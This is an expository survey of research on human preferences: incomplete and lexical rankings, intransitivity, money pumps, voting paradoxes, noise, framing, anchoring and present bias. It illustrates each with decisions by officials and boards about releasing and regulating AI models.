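A range of weights suits someone who is willing to trade but has not settled on a rate. If every weight in the range is above zero, and the scales have no upper limit, a large enough gain in access can make up for any loss of safety. If she accepts every possible set of weights, she can rule out only those options that another option beats on one value and at least matches on the rest. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes a real case in which researchers simulated hundreds of policies for distributing donated livers in the United States and recorded deaths, differences in access between regions, and transport distances. They identified the policies that could not do better on one measure without doing worse on another, and left the choice among them to policymakers.

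Under a strict priority ordering, no amount of the lower value outweighs any amount of the higher. If safety (s) comes before access (a), the rule is:

(s₁, a₁) ≻ (s₂, a₂) if and only if s₁ > s₂, or s₁ = s₂ and a₁ > a₂.

This ranking has no gaps. However, it violates the continuity axiom, so no expected-utility function can represent it.

A constraint rules out some options and leaves the rest to be ranked by other values. For example, an official might rule out any release with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of mass harm, then pick the most useful of the rest. Unlike a priority, a constraint can also forbid a kind of act. Baron and Leshner asked people about a vaccine that would prevent 1,000 children from dying in an epidemic but would itself kill 100. An official who gives strict priority to saving lives would use the vaccine, but a constraint against killing would forbid it.

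The evidence on which of these fits protected values is mixed. Across several such dilemmas, Baron and Leshner found that people with more protected values were willing to cause less harm to prevent a greater harm. This looks like a constraint on acts, though the correlation was modest (−0.35). But *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects* found that in environmental scenarios, people's protected values more often went with a felt duty to act than with a prohibition on acting.

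Strict priority gives odd results when every option carries some small probability of harm, as is usually the case in decisions about AI. Suppose an official gives strict priority to avoiding a mass-casualty accident. Plan A has a 10 in a million chance of causing one and brings benefits of $50 billion. Plan B has a 9.99 in a million chance and brings benefits of $1. She must choose B to avoid an extra risk of 1 in 100 million, even if A's benefits were a thousand times larger.

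If she instead put a finite value V on avoiding the accident, she would choose A whenever V ÷ 100 million was less than $50 billion. That covers any V below $5 quintillion, which is thousands of times what the world produces in a year. Under strict priority, benefits matter only when two plans carry exactly the same risk, which almost never happens. If a new test raised Plan B's estimated risk from 9.99 to 10.01 in a million, she would have to switch to Plan A.

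Giving the accident a utility of minus infinity does not help, because every plan with any chance of an accident would then score minus infinity, whether that chance is 1 in 10 or 1 in a billion. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues observe that people with protected values seem to act as if those values had infinite utility, and question whether the idea is coherent.

A constraint with a threshold avoids these results, but the risks it permits can add up. The official with a limit of 1 in 10,000 will approve a system that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing mass harm. If she approves 1,000 such systems and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 1 per cent, which is 100 times her limit for a single system. She could apply the limit to all the systems together, but then she would have to divide the permitted risk among them, and would again be weighing risk against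 benefit.

### Whether risky choices reveal a rate

Critics can argue that people who deny having an exchange rate between values show by their behaviour that they have one. In a familiar version of the argument, which Baron and Leshner mention, someone who says she would never trade life for money will still cross a street, at some risk of death, to collect $1,000. A reader commenting on Allan McCay's *Apples, Oranges, and AGI*, a post about incommensurability and AI safety, argues more broadly that every action has some chance of trading one value for another, so a person who really had no exchange rate could never act.

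Suppose an official approves an AI system that brings $20 million in benefits for each death it is expected to cause, and rejects another that brings $5 million per expected death. If she is consistent, she values preventing a death at between $5 million and $20 million. More decisions would narrow the range.

Experiments support part of this argument. Baron and Leshner asked 49 people to imagine that they were US officials deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. Possible benefits included cheaper wheat and a halving of child malnutrition in the poorest countries. Possible harms ranged from rare stomach aches to the extinction of several species. The researchers counted a value as protected if a participant said that any harm would make the wheat unacceptable, or that it was unacceptable even without harm. Someone who meant this literally would never approve a wheat that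 carried any risk. But when the benefit was certain, participants with a protected value approved the wheat in 43 per cent of cases where the chance of harm was 1 in 10 million, and in 7.5 per cent where it was 1 in 10. Where participants had no protected value, the approval rates were 86 and 34 per cent.

Participants may have treated 1 in 10 million as zero. But in another experiment, approval also fell as the number of harmful events rose from 1 to 125, an increase that should not matter to someone who finds even one unacceptable. Baron and Leshner call protected values "strong opinions, weakly held".

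People do trade these values, but a modeller also needs them to trade at a steady rate. Suppose the same official rejects a third system that brings $50 million per expected death, because those at risk are children. She seems to value preventing a death at no more than $20 million and at least $50 million. One could give children's deaths a separate rate, but other differences in rate are harder to justify. Ritov and Baron (1999), in *Protected values and omission bias*, found that some people will sacrifice a value more readily to prevent a loss than to obtain a gain, and the same result can often count as either. Baron (1997), in *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions*, reports that people's valuations often ignore how much of a good is at stake. If a person would pay $50 to protect one forest and also $50 to protect ten, the implied price of a forest is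 either $50 or $5.

Baron regards such patterns as biases, and a critic can hope that reflection would remove them. When Baron and Leshner asked people to think of exceptions to their protected values, the share of the questioned values that they still treated as absolute fell from 48 to 34 per cent. This shows that people became more willing to make trade-offs, but not that they agreed on a rate. A person without a rate can still choose, since by Sen's standard she may take any option that no other option beats. A rate inferred from her past decisions is probably a fair guide to similar decisions, but for unfamiliar ones it would be safer to use the whole range of rates that those past decisions imply.

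### What human choosers can do

Wang's paper is mainly about AI systems designed to maximise a score, but it contrasts them with people. People can recognise when they neither prefer one of two options nor find them equal, and they can often then come to prefer one by deliberating, without learning anything new. Wang's main example is a student of the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre, who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother. If the student reasons his way to joining, he has changed his priorities, which tossing a coin would not do.

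This second ability makes it harder to infer a rate. Suppose a traveller takes a holiday in Lisbon, which is cheaper, instead of Barcelona, which has Gaudí's architecture. Like the commissioner's vote on a licence, her choice does not show whether she preferred Lisbon or could not rank the cities and picked one arbitrarily. Wang adds that she may have been unable to rank them at first and then reasoned her way to a preference. Her choice reveals no exchange rate between money and architecture if she picked arbitrarily, and if she reasoned her way to Lisbon, the rate it reveals did not exist when she began.

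A researcher could ask her which it was, but Wang doubts that most people can reliably distinguish an inability to rank two options from indifference or uncertainty. This doubt is in tension with the claim that people can recognise hard choices. The paper is philosophical and reports no experiment that would settle the point.

Wang also suggests that if Sartre's student had found his decision easy, we would think something was wrong with him and trust him less. The hospital experiment supports this for tragic choices, since participants judged Robert more harshly when he chose quickly between two boys. When the choice was between a boy and a million dollars, they judged him more harshly for hesitating. An official deciding about AI may therefore lose public trust by deciding quickly if people see lives on both sides of the decision, or by hesitating if they see lives on one side and money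 on the other.

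## Preferences that run in a circle, in individuals and in groups

Unlike someone with an incomplete ranking, someone whose preferences run in a circle can compare every pair of options, but still has no best one. Suppose an AI company has three plans for releasing a model, and a manager scores each from 1 to 3 on three criteria.

| Plan | Safety | Speed | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
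| B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 |

If she prefers whichever of two plans is better on more criteria, she ranks B over A, because B is faster and earns more. She also ranks C over B, because C is safer and earns more, and A over C, because A is safer and faster. No utility function can represent preferences that run in a circle like this.

Her rule produces a circle because it ignores the size of each difference. B beats A by one point on speed and one on revenue, but loses by two on safety. If she added up the scores, all three plans would tie at 6. Any other fixed weights would also give each plan a single total, so they could not produce a circle.

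### Tversky's experiments

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, described a general family of rules that compare options one criterion at a time. A person using such a rule ranks x at least as high as y when

φ₁[u₁(x) − u₁(y)] + … + φₙ[uₙ(x) − uₙ(y)] ≥ 0.

Here uᵢ is an option's value on criterion i, and φᵢ converts a difference on that criterion into an advantage or disadvantage. Tversky proved that with three or more criteria, such preferences are always transitive only if every φᵢ is linear, so that doubling a difference doubles its effect. The manager's rule is far from linear, because she treats a two-point difference the same as a one-point difference.

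Other rules in the family look sensible. An official might trust a safety test only to within 3 points, so she picks the safer of two models if their safety scores differ by more than that, and the more useful one otherwise. Suppose models K, L and M score 80, 83 and 86 for safety, and 9, 7 and 5 for usefulness. Then she prefers K to L and L to M, but M to K.

To see whether people use such rules, Tversky offered Harvard undergraduates pairs drawn from five gambles. Gamble a gave a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00. Each later gamble added 1 in 24 to the chance and took 25 cents off the prize, ending with e, an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. The cards showed the chances as black sectors of a disc, so small differences were hard to judge. Tversky expected some students to choose the bigger prize between neighbouring gambles, but the better chance between a and e. He screened 18 students, kept the eight who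 showed signs of this pattern, and had each of them choose 20 times between every pair over five weekly sessions.

One of the eight students chose gamble a over gamble b 75 per cent of the time, b over c 85 per cent, c over d 80 per cent and d over e 85 per cent, but chose a over e only 15 per cent of the time. Tversky counted one gamble as preferred to another if a student chose it more than half the time. By that standard, six of the eight had circular preferences, and for five of them the departure from transitivity was statistically significant on his test.

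In a second experiment, Tversky selected 15 students from a group of 36 and asked them to choose between imaginary college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. The students' choices formed a circle in about 31 per cent of the sets of three applicants, compared with the 20 per cent that Tversky estimated for a transitive ranking with some random variation. None of the students had noticed their choices forming circles, and a few insisted that this was impossible. Because Tversky selected his participants, these results show that circles can occur but not how common they are.

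### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, found another inconsistency by asking for the same preference in two ways. They had 173 students choose between pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and otherwise lost $1. The riskier bet gave a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and otherwise lost $2. Each was worth about $3.95 on average. After an hour of other work, the students imagined they owned each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for.

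In every pair where they had chosen the safer bet, 127 of the students (73 per cent) put a higher price on the riskier one. The opposite reversal was rare, and 144 students never made it. If errors alone explained the reversals, the two kinds should have been about equally common.

The students in that experiment did not play the bets. In a smaller experiment, 14 students played for money after the experimenter had reminded them of their earlier answers and invited them to reconsider. Six still reversed every time they had chosen the safer bet, and five did so some of the time. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic later found reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas.

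The economists David Grether and Charles Plott designed the experiments in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) to discredit the psychologists' findings as applied to economics. The reversals persisted. Grether and Plott found that real stakes made them stronger, though later researchers have questioned the measure used in that comparison.

Suppose a student chooses the safer of two bets but prices it at $4 and the riskier one at $6. Taken literally, her prices mean she is indifferent between the riskier bet and $6, and between the safer bet and $4. Since she prefers $6 to $4, her preferences run in a circle. But Lichtenstein and Slovic think she is using two different procedures. To set a price, people seem to start from the amount they could win and adjust it down by too little. When choosing, they can compare the two bets' chances of winning directly.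 On this account, her ranking depends on the question, and she may have no circular ranking. A regulator could do the same thing by picking the stricter of two rules in a meeting and then assigning the looser one a larger net benefit in a cost-benefit analysis.

### Whether the circles are real

Frequencies like those Tversky recorded can come from someone who never has circular preferences. Suppose the manager thinks only about safety on a third of days, only about speed on another third, and only about revenue on the rest. From best to worst, she ranks the plans A, C, B on safety days, B, A, C on speed days, and C, B, A on revenue days. Her ranking is transitive every day, yet over many days she chooses B over A, C over B, and A over C, each two-thirds of the time. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, make this point with a professor who always picks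 the meeting place nearest to where she has just taught.

They propose a test that allows for such changes. If someone prefers x to y on 90 per cent of days and y to z on 90 per cent, at least one of those preferences is missing on at most 20 per cent of days. On the other 80 per cent or more she has both, so if her rankings are transitive she must also prefer x to z. In general, where P(x, y) is the probability that she chooses x over y,

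P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1.

This is called the triangle inequality. When there are up to five options and people always have to choose, some mixture of transitive rankings can produce a set of choice probabilities if and only if the probabilities satisfy every inequality of this kind. The manager's probabilities just satisfy them. For C, B and A, the sum is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which is the most the inequality allows.

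The student in Tversky's experiment who chose a over e only 15 per cent of the time also chose a over d 45 per cent of the time and d over e 85 per cent of the time, which gives 0.45 + 0.85 − 0.15 = 1.15, above the limit of 1. But the student made only 20 choices per pair, and when Regenwetter and colleagues tested all the inequalities together, chance could easily explain the excess (p = 0.34). Only one of Tversky's eight students violated the inequalities significantly. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne had already shown in 1985 that Tversky's own test used the wrong statistical distribution, and that only one of his violations remained significant under the correct one.

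Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, adding a second set of cash gambles and a set with prizes such as coffees and film rentals. Only one student violated the inequalities significantly, doing so in both cash sets but not in the set with other prizes.

Passing this test does not prove that a person's preferences are transitive. Someone whose preferences ran round the circle in one direction half the time and in the other direction the rest would choose each option in a pair half the time, and would pass easily. Regenwetter and colleagues accept that some mixture of intransitive preferences might also fit their data, but argue that the simpler model should stand until someone finds a better one.

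Later analyses give less support to transitivity. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies that compared the triangle inequalities with a model that places no restriction on choices. The studies found strong evidence against the inequalities for three of Tversky's eight students, and for about a quarter of participants across later replications. The paper also compares two explanations for the circles. For about a fifth of participants, a model in which people weigh every difference fitted better than one in which they ignore differences below a threshold, so circles need not come from overlooking information.

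*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) uses response times to distinguish circular preferences from random error. People generally decide more slowly when they are close to indifferent, which is also when error is most likely to change their choice. If error caused most circles, the circles would usually include at least one slow choice. In two existing datasets, 54 and 90 per cent of the circles contained only choices that were fast for the person making them.

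This count alone would not show that the manager whose criterion changes daily has circular preferences, because she might answer quickly every day. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues therefore developed a stricter method that counts a circle only if choice frequencies and response times together reveal each preference in it under any form of noise, including changing transitive rankings. They still found substantial numbers of circles in both datasets. In a typical case, a person repeatedly gave up a little of the prize for a slightly better chance of winning, then gave up a large part of that chance to get the bigger prize back. Tversky's students mostly circled in the opposite direction, so a modeller who expects a circle may still not know which way it will run.

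A minority of people therefore probably do have circular preferences, but many apparent circles can be explained by rankings that change over time while remaining transitive. The evidence comes largely from lotteries, including some designed to produce circles. It gives no estimate of how often officials or executives have circular preferences about AI.

### Pumping money from a circle

The manager seems easy to exploit with a money pump. If she has adopted Plan A and a contractor charges a small fee for each change, she will pay to move to B, then to C, and then back to A.

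Foresight can protect her if she knows that the contractor will make these three offers and will stop as soon as she refuses one. She can see that if she held C, she would pay to return to A, so accepting C means ending up with A. Since she prefers B to A, she refuses C and keeps B, having paid one fee for a change she wanted.

A different series of offers defeats foresight. In a version that Gustafsson discusses in his work on money pumps, she starts with A, and each offer ends the series if she accepts it:

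1. keep A, but pay a small fee
2. C
3. B

She would accept B at the last offer, because she prefers it to A. Refusing C at the second offer would therefore leave her with B, so she would accept C. At the first offer, she is in effect choosing between C and A with a fee. She prefers A by more than the fee, so she pays. Had she refused all three offers, she would have had A without paying.

The manager could resolve in advance to refuse every offer, but she would then have to turn down B at the last one, although she prefers it to A. Thornley's policy would let the regulator with gaps in her ranking protect herself without ever acting against a preference, but the manager has no such option, because whichever plan she ends up with, she prefers another that she could have had.

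An exploiter also needs to know a person's preferences and control what she is offered. Lichtenstein and Slovic tried the money-pump argument on 11 students who had reversed their preferences. The experimenter would sell a student the riskier bet at her own high price, swap it for the safer bet she had chosen, and buy that back at her lower price. At prices of $6 and $4, she would lose $2 each cycle. Six students changed some answers after a little persuasion, three changed theirs only after hearing about the money pump, and two refused to change anything. Lichtenstein and Slovic doubt that the students were irrational, since their shortcuts save effort and situations are not usually set up to exploit them.

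A successful money pump also doesn't prove that someone's preferences are circular. The manager's ranking is transitive each day but changes between days, so a contractor could exploit the manager by offering B on a speed day, C on a revenue day and A on a safety day.

### The same table as a board meeting

Suppose that three board members vote on the plans, and that each column of the table shows one member's ranking. The safety member ranks them A, C, B; the speed member ranks them B, A, C; and the revenue member ranks them C, B, A. Two of the three prefer B to A, two prefer C to B, and two prefer A to C. The Marquis de Condorcet described such voting cycles in 1785. The arithmetic is the same as for the manager whose criterion changes daily, except that members replace days. A survey of AI users can also show circular majority preferences even if no individual user's preferences are circular.

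A cycle requires a particular pattern of disagreement. Each of three members can rank three plans in six ways, which gives 216 combinations of rankings, and only 12 of these produce a cycle. But real disagreements are not random, and a board whose members each champion a different goal may be especially prone to cycles.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the difficulty goes beyond majority voting. He considered rules that turn the rankings of two or more people into a complete and transitive group ranking, and asked whether any such rule could meet these conditions:

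- It works whatever rankings the members have.
- If every member prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how the members rank those two.
- No member's preferences always prevail.

When there are three or more options, no rule that always gives a transitive ranking meets all four conditions. Majority voting meets them, but its ranking is not always transitive. Awarding 3, 2 and 1 points for first, second and third place always gives a transitive ranking but breaks the third condition. On the original rankings, each plan gets 6 points. If the safety member moves C from second place to last, B rises to 7 points and A stays at 6. The group now ranks B above A, although no member has changed her mind about those two plans.

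Arrow's result applies to rules that use only the members' rankings. A board could avoid it by adding up its members' utilities, but it would first need a way to compare one person's utility with another's, which the axioms of utility theory do not provide. The manager deciding alone has an easier task because she only has to settle her own weights for safety, speed and revenue.

### When the board's reasons contradict its decision

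Groups can also contradict themselves about facts. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit studied what Pettit called the discursive dilemma. Suppose a board agrees to release a model if and only if it has passed its safety tests and has adequate safeguards against misuse.

| Member | Passed the tests? | Safeguards adequate? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
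| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's answers are consistent, but a majority accepts each condition for release and a majority opposes release. The members disagree only in their beliefs about the model, so they may all want the same thing. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that this problem, too, extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group judgements if it accepts any consistent answers from the members, treats the members equally, and settles each question in the same way from their answers to that question alone.

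If the board votes only on the two conditions and lets those votes settle the decision, it will release a model that two of its three members want to hold back. This gives the second member a reason to misreport her view, because she could block the release by voting that the model had failed its tests. If the board votes only on release, it will hold the model back but be unable to tell a regulator which condition the model failed, since for each condition a majority thinks the model met it. Whoever chooses the questions put to the vote can therefore decide whether the model is released.

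### Ways to restore consistency

A group can avoid conflict between its members' votes by letting one person decide. If a chief executive decides alone and her preferences are complete and transitive, so are the company's. Modellers who give a company one utility function often assume something like this, although employees and directors may disagree. The other members' preferences then count only if the chief executive cares about them, and their knowledge counts only if she listens. Letting her decide also doesn't help if her own preferences run in a circle.

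An agenda setter can end a voting cycle by choosing the order of the votes. If the board first votes between A and B, B wins and then loses to C. If it starts with B and C, C wins and then loses to A. If it starts with A and C, A wins and then loses to B. In each case, the plan left out of the first vote wins in the end. The board reaches a decision, but the decision depends on the order of the votes, and a majority still prefers another plan.

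Members who look ahead can thwart the agenda setter. When A faces B first, the speed member can see that B would then lose to C, her least favourite plan. If she votes for A instead, A wins that vote and then beats C. Predicting the result therefore requires knowing the members' rankings, the order of the votes and whether the members vote strategically.

Majority voting works better when the members see their options as points along a single line. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that an odd number of voters cannot produce a cycle if each has a favourite point on a shared line and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction. The middle voter's favourite then beats every alternative. Suppose the board is choosing between releasing a model now, in three months or in six, and the members disagree only about how much testing is enough. Members who want the earliest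 release will prefer three months to six, and members who want the latest will prefer three months to now, so no one will rank three months last. No ordering of the plans in the original table fits this pattern, because each plan is some member's last choice.

This condition depends on what the members want, so a chair cannot impose it by declaring that the vote is about testing time. A member might prefer either immediate release or a six-month delay to a three-month delay, thinking that three months would lose the market without allowing a proper audit. If the chair keeps the vote orderly by excluding everything except testing time, the board will ignore considerations, such as revenue, that some members regard as decisive.

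## Preferences that change with time and wording

A board can contradict itself between votes even when no member's ranking changes, but individual rankings also change. Suppose an official prefers a strict testing rule for AI models in March and a looser one in September. She may have been close to indifferent and answered partly at random both times, or the second questionnaire may have described the rules differently. The cost of testing may have been months away in March but due that week in September. Or she may have come to care less about safety. A modeller can average out random answers, but averaging the March and September answers would misrepresent an official whose values have permanently changed.

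### Random noise

In the logit model, the chance that a person chooses A over B is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/t)),

where d is the utility of A minus the utility of B, and t is the amount of noise, the inverse of the reliability β in the machine-learning version. If t is 1 and the official prefers the strict rule by 0.5, she gives different answers on two separate occasions 47 per cent of the time. If she prefers it by 3, she gives different answers only 9 per cent of the time. Noise alone should therefore produce many reversals in close calls and few in easy ones, and no more of them after a year than after a day.

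We can estimate only the ratio d/t from someone's choices, because doubling both d and t leaves every probability the same. If an official often changes her answer, she may have a weak preference (small d) or a lot of noise in her choices (large t), and we cannot tell which from her choices alone.

Noise can even overturn a majority without anyone's preferences changing. Suppose 60 of 100 officials prefer rule A by 1 and the other 40 prefer rule B by 4. With t at 0.5, about 53 choose A. With t at 4, only about 44 do, because the 60 have weaker preferences and so noise makes them choose against their preferences more often than the 40.

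*Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to the reversals that Lichtenstein and Slovic found between choosing bets and pricing them. If one task is noisier than the other, the share of people who favour the safer bet can differ between the tasks even when their preferences are stable. Even under its strictest assumptions about noise, the paper could statistically rule out stable preferences in only 20 per cent of 323 earlier experiments.

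Newer experiments had collected both kinds of answer from the same people, which allowed a more powerful test. Assuming that tastes and noise both follow normal distributions, O'Donoghue and colleagues rejected stable preferences in roughly 80 per cent of 84 groupings of these data. These rejections mean that either preferences were unstable or the assumption of normal distributions was wrong. People looked more cautious when choosing than when pricing, which is the usual finding, in only about half of the groupings. In the rest, they looked more cautious when pricing.

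### Kidney choices repeated over two weeks

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) measured how often people change their answers to the same moral question. They recruited 30 people for the first study and 82 for the second, and asked them to decide which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants saw 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the first study, the patients differed in how much life they would gain, their child dependents, their past drinking and their past crimes. In the second, they differed in years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, hours they could work after the transplant, and obesity.

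Every session repeated six pairs, with the patients and features reordered so that participants would be less likely to recognise them. The researchers analysed the 19 and 52 people who gave at least 300 answers. They defined stability as the share of times a person gave their most frequent answer to a pair.

Three of the six pairs were uncontroversial, and average stability for each was at least 99 per cent in both studies. In the second study, participants departed from their usual answer 12 to 14 per cent of the time on the three controversial pairs. In one of these pairs, Patient A had waited longer and had an elderly dependent, while Patient B would gain 20 years of life instead of 10. Participants chose A 53 per cent of the time. Only one pair proved controversial in the first study, and participants departed from their usual answer on it 10 per cent of the time. The paper's abstract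 gives a range of about 10 to 18 per cent for controversial cases, but its discussion gives 10 to 15 per cent.

People varied widely around these averages. In the second study, some participants never changed their answer to a controversial pair and others split their answers evenly, but only 5 of the 52 never changed an answer on any of the six pairs. The measure also makes people look more stable than asking the same question twice would. Someone who gives her usual answer 86 per cent of the time will, if asked twice, give two different answers about 24 per cent of the time.

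Noise in close calls explains much of this. Boerstler and colleagues used a logit model to estimate how much weight each participant gave to each feature, then summed the weighted features into a priority score for each patient. On the controversial pairs, participants' answers were more stable when their scores for the two patients were further apart (a correlation of 0.43). Participants do not seem to have been rushing, because they took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice. In the second study they could also go back and correct a slip, but did so in fewer than 2 per cent of trials. However, a participant who was indifferent between two patients, or unable to rank them, could also have switched between them without her ranking changing.

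To look for changes in how people decided, the researchers then fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, two models of the same person made the same prediction for about 80 per cent of pairs, while models of different people did so for 73 per cent. Models fitted to so few answers are imprecise, so the researchers also fitted models to the answers of an imaginary participant who always applied one fixed rule. Those models made the same prediction for 89 per cent of pairs.

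Boerstler and colleagues take the gap between 80 and 89 per cent as evidence that people changed how they made decisions from one session to the next. They may be right, but random errors could also produce such a gap. The imaginary participant behind the 89 per cent figure made none, whereas a real person who made some would fall short of 89 per cent even with constant weights.

In their larger follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) found better evidence of shifting weights. The 404 people they analysed completed three to five sessions and changed their answers 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. Models of the same person agreed less when the sessions were further apart. Constant noise would not produce that pattern, though the correlation was weak (−0.12).

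Many of the steadier participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been working out what mattered to them, or taking a shortcut because they were tired. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices rarely show why an individual changed, even when researchers collect them repeatedly. Both papers studied members of the public judging imaginary patients, and doctors might be steadier.

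### Wording and reference points

Changes of wording can push many people's choices in the same direction. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 per cent chose the first programme. Another 155 students read the same choice described in terms of deaths. They were told that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22 per cent chose the first programme.

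Tversky and Kahneman explain this with prospect theory, in which people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Each additional life or dollar matters less the further it is from that point. Suppose a gain of x lives has a value of √x and a loss of x lives has a value of −2√x. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth 14.1, and the gamble is worth a third of √600, or 8.2. When the description is in deaths, the certain option is worth −40 and the gamble −32.7. The same person therefore prefers certainty under one description and the gamble under the other. (The full theory also adjusts the probabilities.)

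The 2 in that example represents loss aversion, the tendency for losses to weigh more than gains of the same size. It makes no difference in the disease problem, where each description contains only gains or only losses, but it matters when a choice involves both. Suppose a regulator counts each point gained as 1 and each point lost as −2. A new rule that adds 10 points of safety and removes 8 points of access is worth 10 − 16 = −6 to her, so she rejects it. If the rule were already in force, repealing it would be worth 8 − 20 = −12, so she would keep it. She favours whichever option is already in place, as in Bewley's model, but here she can always rank the two.

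Later researchers have usually found a smaller effect in the disease problem. Gaines (2025) reports in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* that 36 research teams repeated the experiment and found an effect 53 to 67 per cent as large as the original. Gaines put a version about COVID-19 restrictions to 1,000 Americans in 2020, and answers to the two wordings differed by only about 5 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Most other replications during the pandemic found effects at least as large as those of the 36 teams.

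The two descriptions may not mean quite the same thing. A programme that "saves 200 people" might save more, since the description does not mention the other 400. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, tested this in an experiment with 1,697 people, 477 of whom chose between options described in full. Mismatched descriptions caused part of the usual framing effect, but DeKay still found an effect when the descriptions were complete and matched.

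Wording can also convey information. An official who hears a colleague call a model "95 per cent safe" may infer that the colleague favours releasing it, which changes her beliefs but not her tastes. Researchers have run framing experiments on politicians too, and the wording of survey questions affects AI researchers' forecasts.

### Values that people construct when asked

Some people may have no settled value for an option until someone asks for one. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products, including wines, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student said whether they would buy each product at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then named the most they would pay. The students knew they might have to buy something based on their answers.

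Ariely and colleagues asked students whether they would buy various products at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then asked the most they would pay. Students whose numbers were in the top fifth would pay $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth would pay $16. Yet more than 95 per cent valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball. Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices. A student who might pay anything from $5 to $30 for an ordinary wine may agree to $25 because that was the price she was asked about. She will then price a better wine above $25 to be consistent.

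Unfamiliarity does not fully explain the result. In another experiment, 132 people listened to an unpleasant sound and then said how much they would need to be paid to hear it again. Those first asked about a payment of 10 cents wanted about 40 cents on average, and those first asked about 50 cents wanted about 60. *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, by the same three researchers, reports that people who have sampled an experience sometimes do not know whether it is good or bad.

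The size of these effects is less certain. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, finds that seeing a number before making a judgement has a large average effect. But the effect was weaker or absent when the number was random and when people had incentives to answer well, and both conditions applied in the social security experiment. However, Data Colada, a blog about research methods, reports successful classroom replications of that experiment and considers selective reporting an unlikely explanation for the original results.

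If values form in this way, orderly decisions are weak evidence that a person had a utility function beforehand. A regulator could pick her first fine for an AI company almost arbitrarily and then set larger fines for worse offences. A utility function might fit all her fines, but it would not show what fines she would have set if someone had first suggested a different figure.

### Impatience that reverses plans

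Suppose an AI company can run a safety test that costs 6 at the time and yields a benefit of 8 a month later. The manager in charge has present bias, which means she gives extra weight to immediate payoffs. She multiplies all later payoffs by 0.6, however far off they are.

In January she considers a test planned for March. Both the cost and the benefit lie in the future, so the test is worth 0.6 × (−6 + 8) = 1.2, and she approves it. In March the cost is immediate but the benefit is still in the future, so the test is worth −6 + 0.6 × 8 = −1.2, and she puts it off until April. In March, the April test looks worthwhile, just as the March test did in January, and she may keep postponing it indefinitely.

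Ordinary impatience does not have this effect. Someone who multiplied payoffs by 0.6 for each month of delay would also value the test at −1.2 in March. In February she would value it at 0.6 × −1.2 = −0.72, so she would reject it on both dates.

A manager who foresees that her preference will reverse has a reason to restrict her later choices. In January she could sign a contract that charges her 2 if she skips the test. Under that contract, taking the test in March is worth −1.2 and skipping it is worth −2, so she takes it. She might also support a law in January that makes the test compulsory, although she would vote against it in March. A manager who wrongly expects to keep to her plans would see no need for the contract or the law.

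Some people want to restrict their own later choices. In an experiment published in 2006, the economists Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin offered customers of a Philippine bank an account that locked up their savings until a date or amount they had chosen. Of those offered the account, 28 per cent opened one.

Binding commitments can do harm when circumstances change. If the test turns out to cost 10, it is not worth doing even by the manager's standards in January. The contract would let her pay 2 to skip the test, but a law without exceptions would still require it. A company may also seek commitments for reasons unrelated to present bias, such as reassuring its rivals or restricting its future managers.

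### Lasting change

Some experiences can permanently change what a person values, as can deliberate argument. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that decision theory cannot guide people through such changes in the usual way. Her best-known example is the decision to have a first child. She thinks people cannot know what being a parent will be like for them until they become one, so they cannot assign it a utility in advance. Becoming a parent may also change what they care about most. They may then rank the outcomes differently than they did before, and expected utility theory does not settle which ranking should count. Someone deciding whether to rely on an AI companion every day may face a smaller version of this problem.

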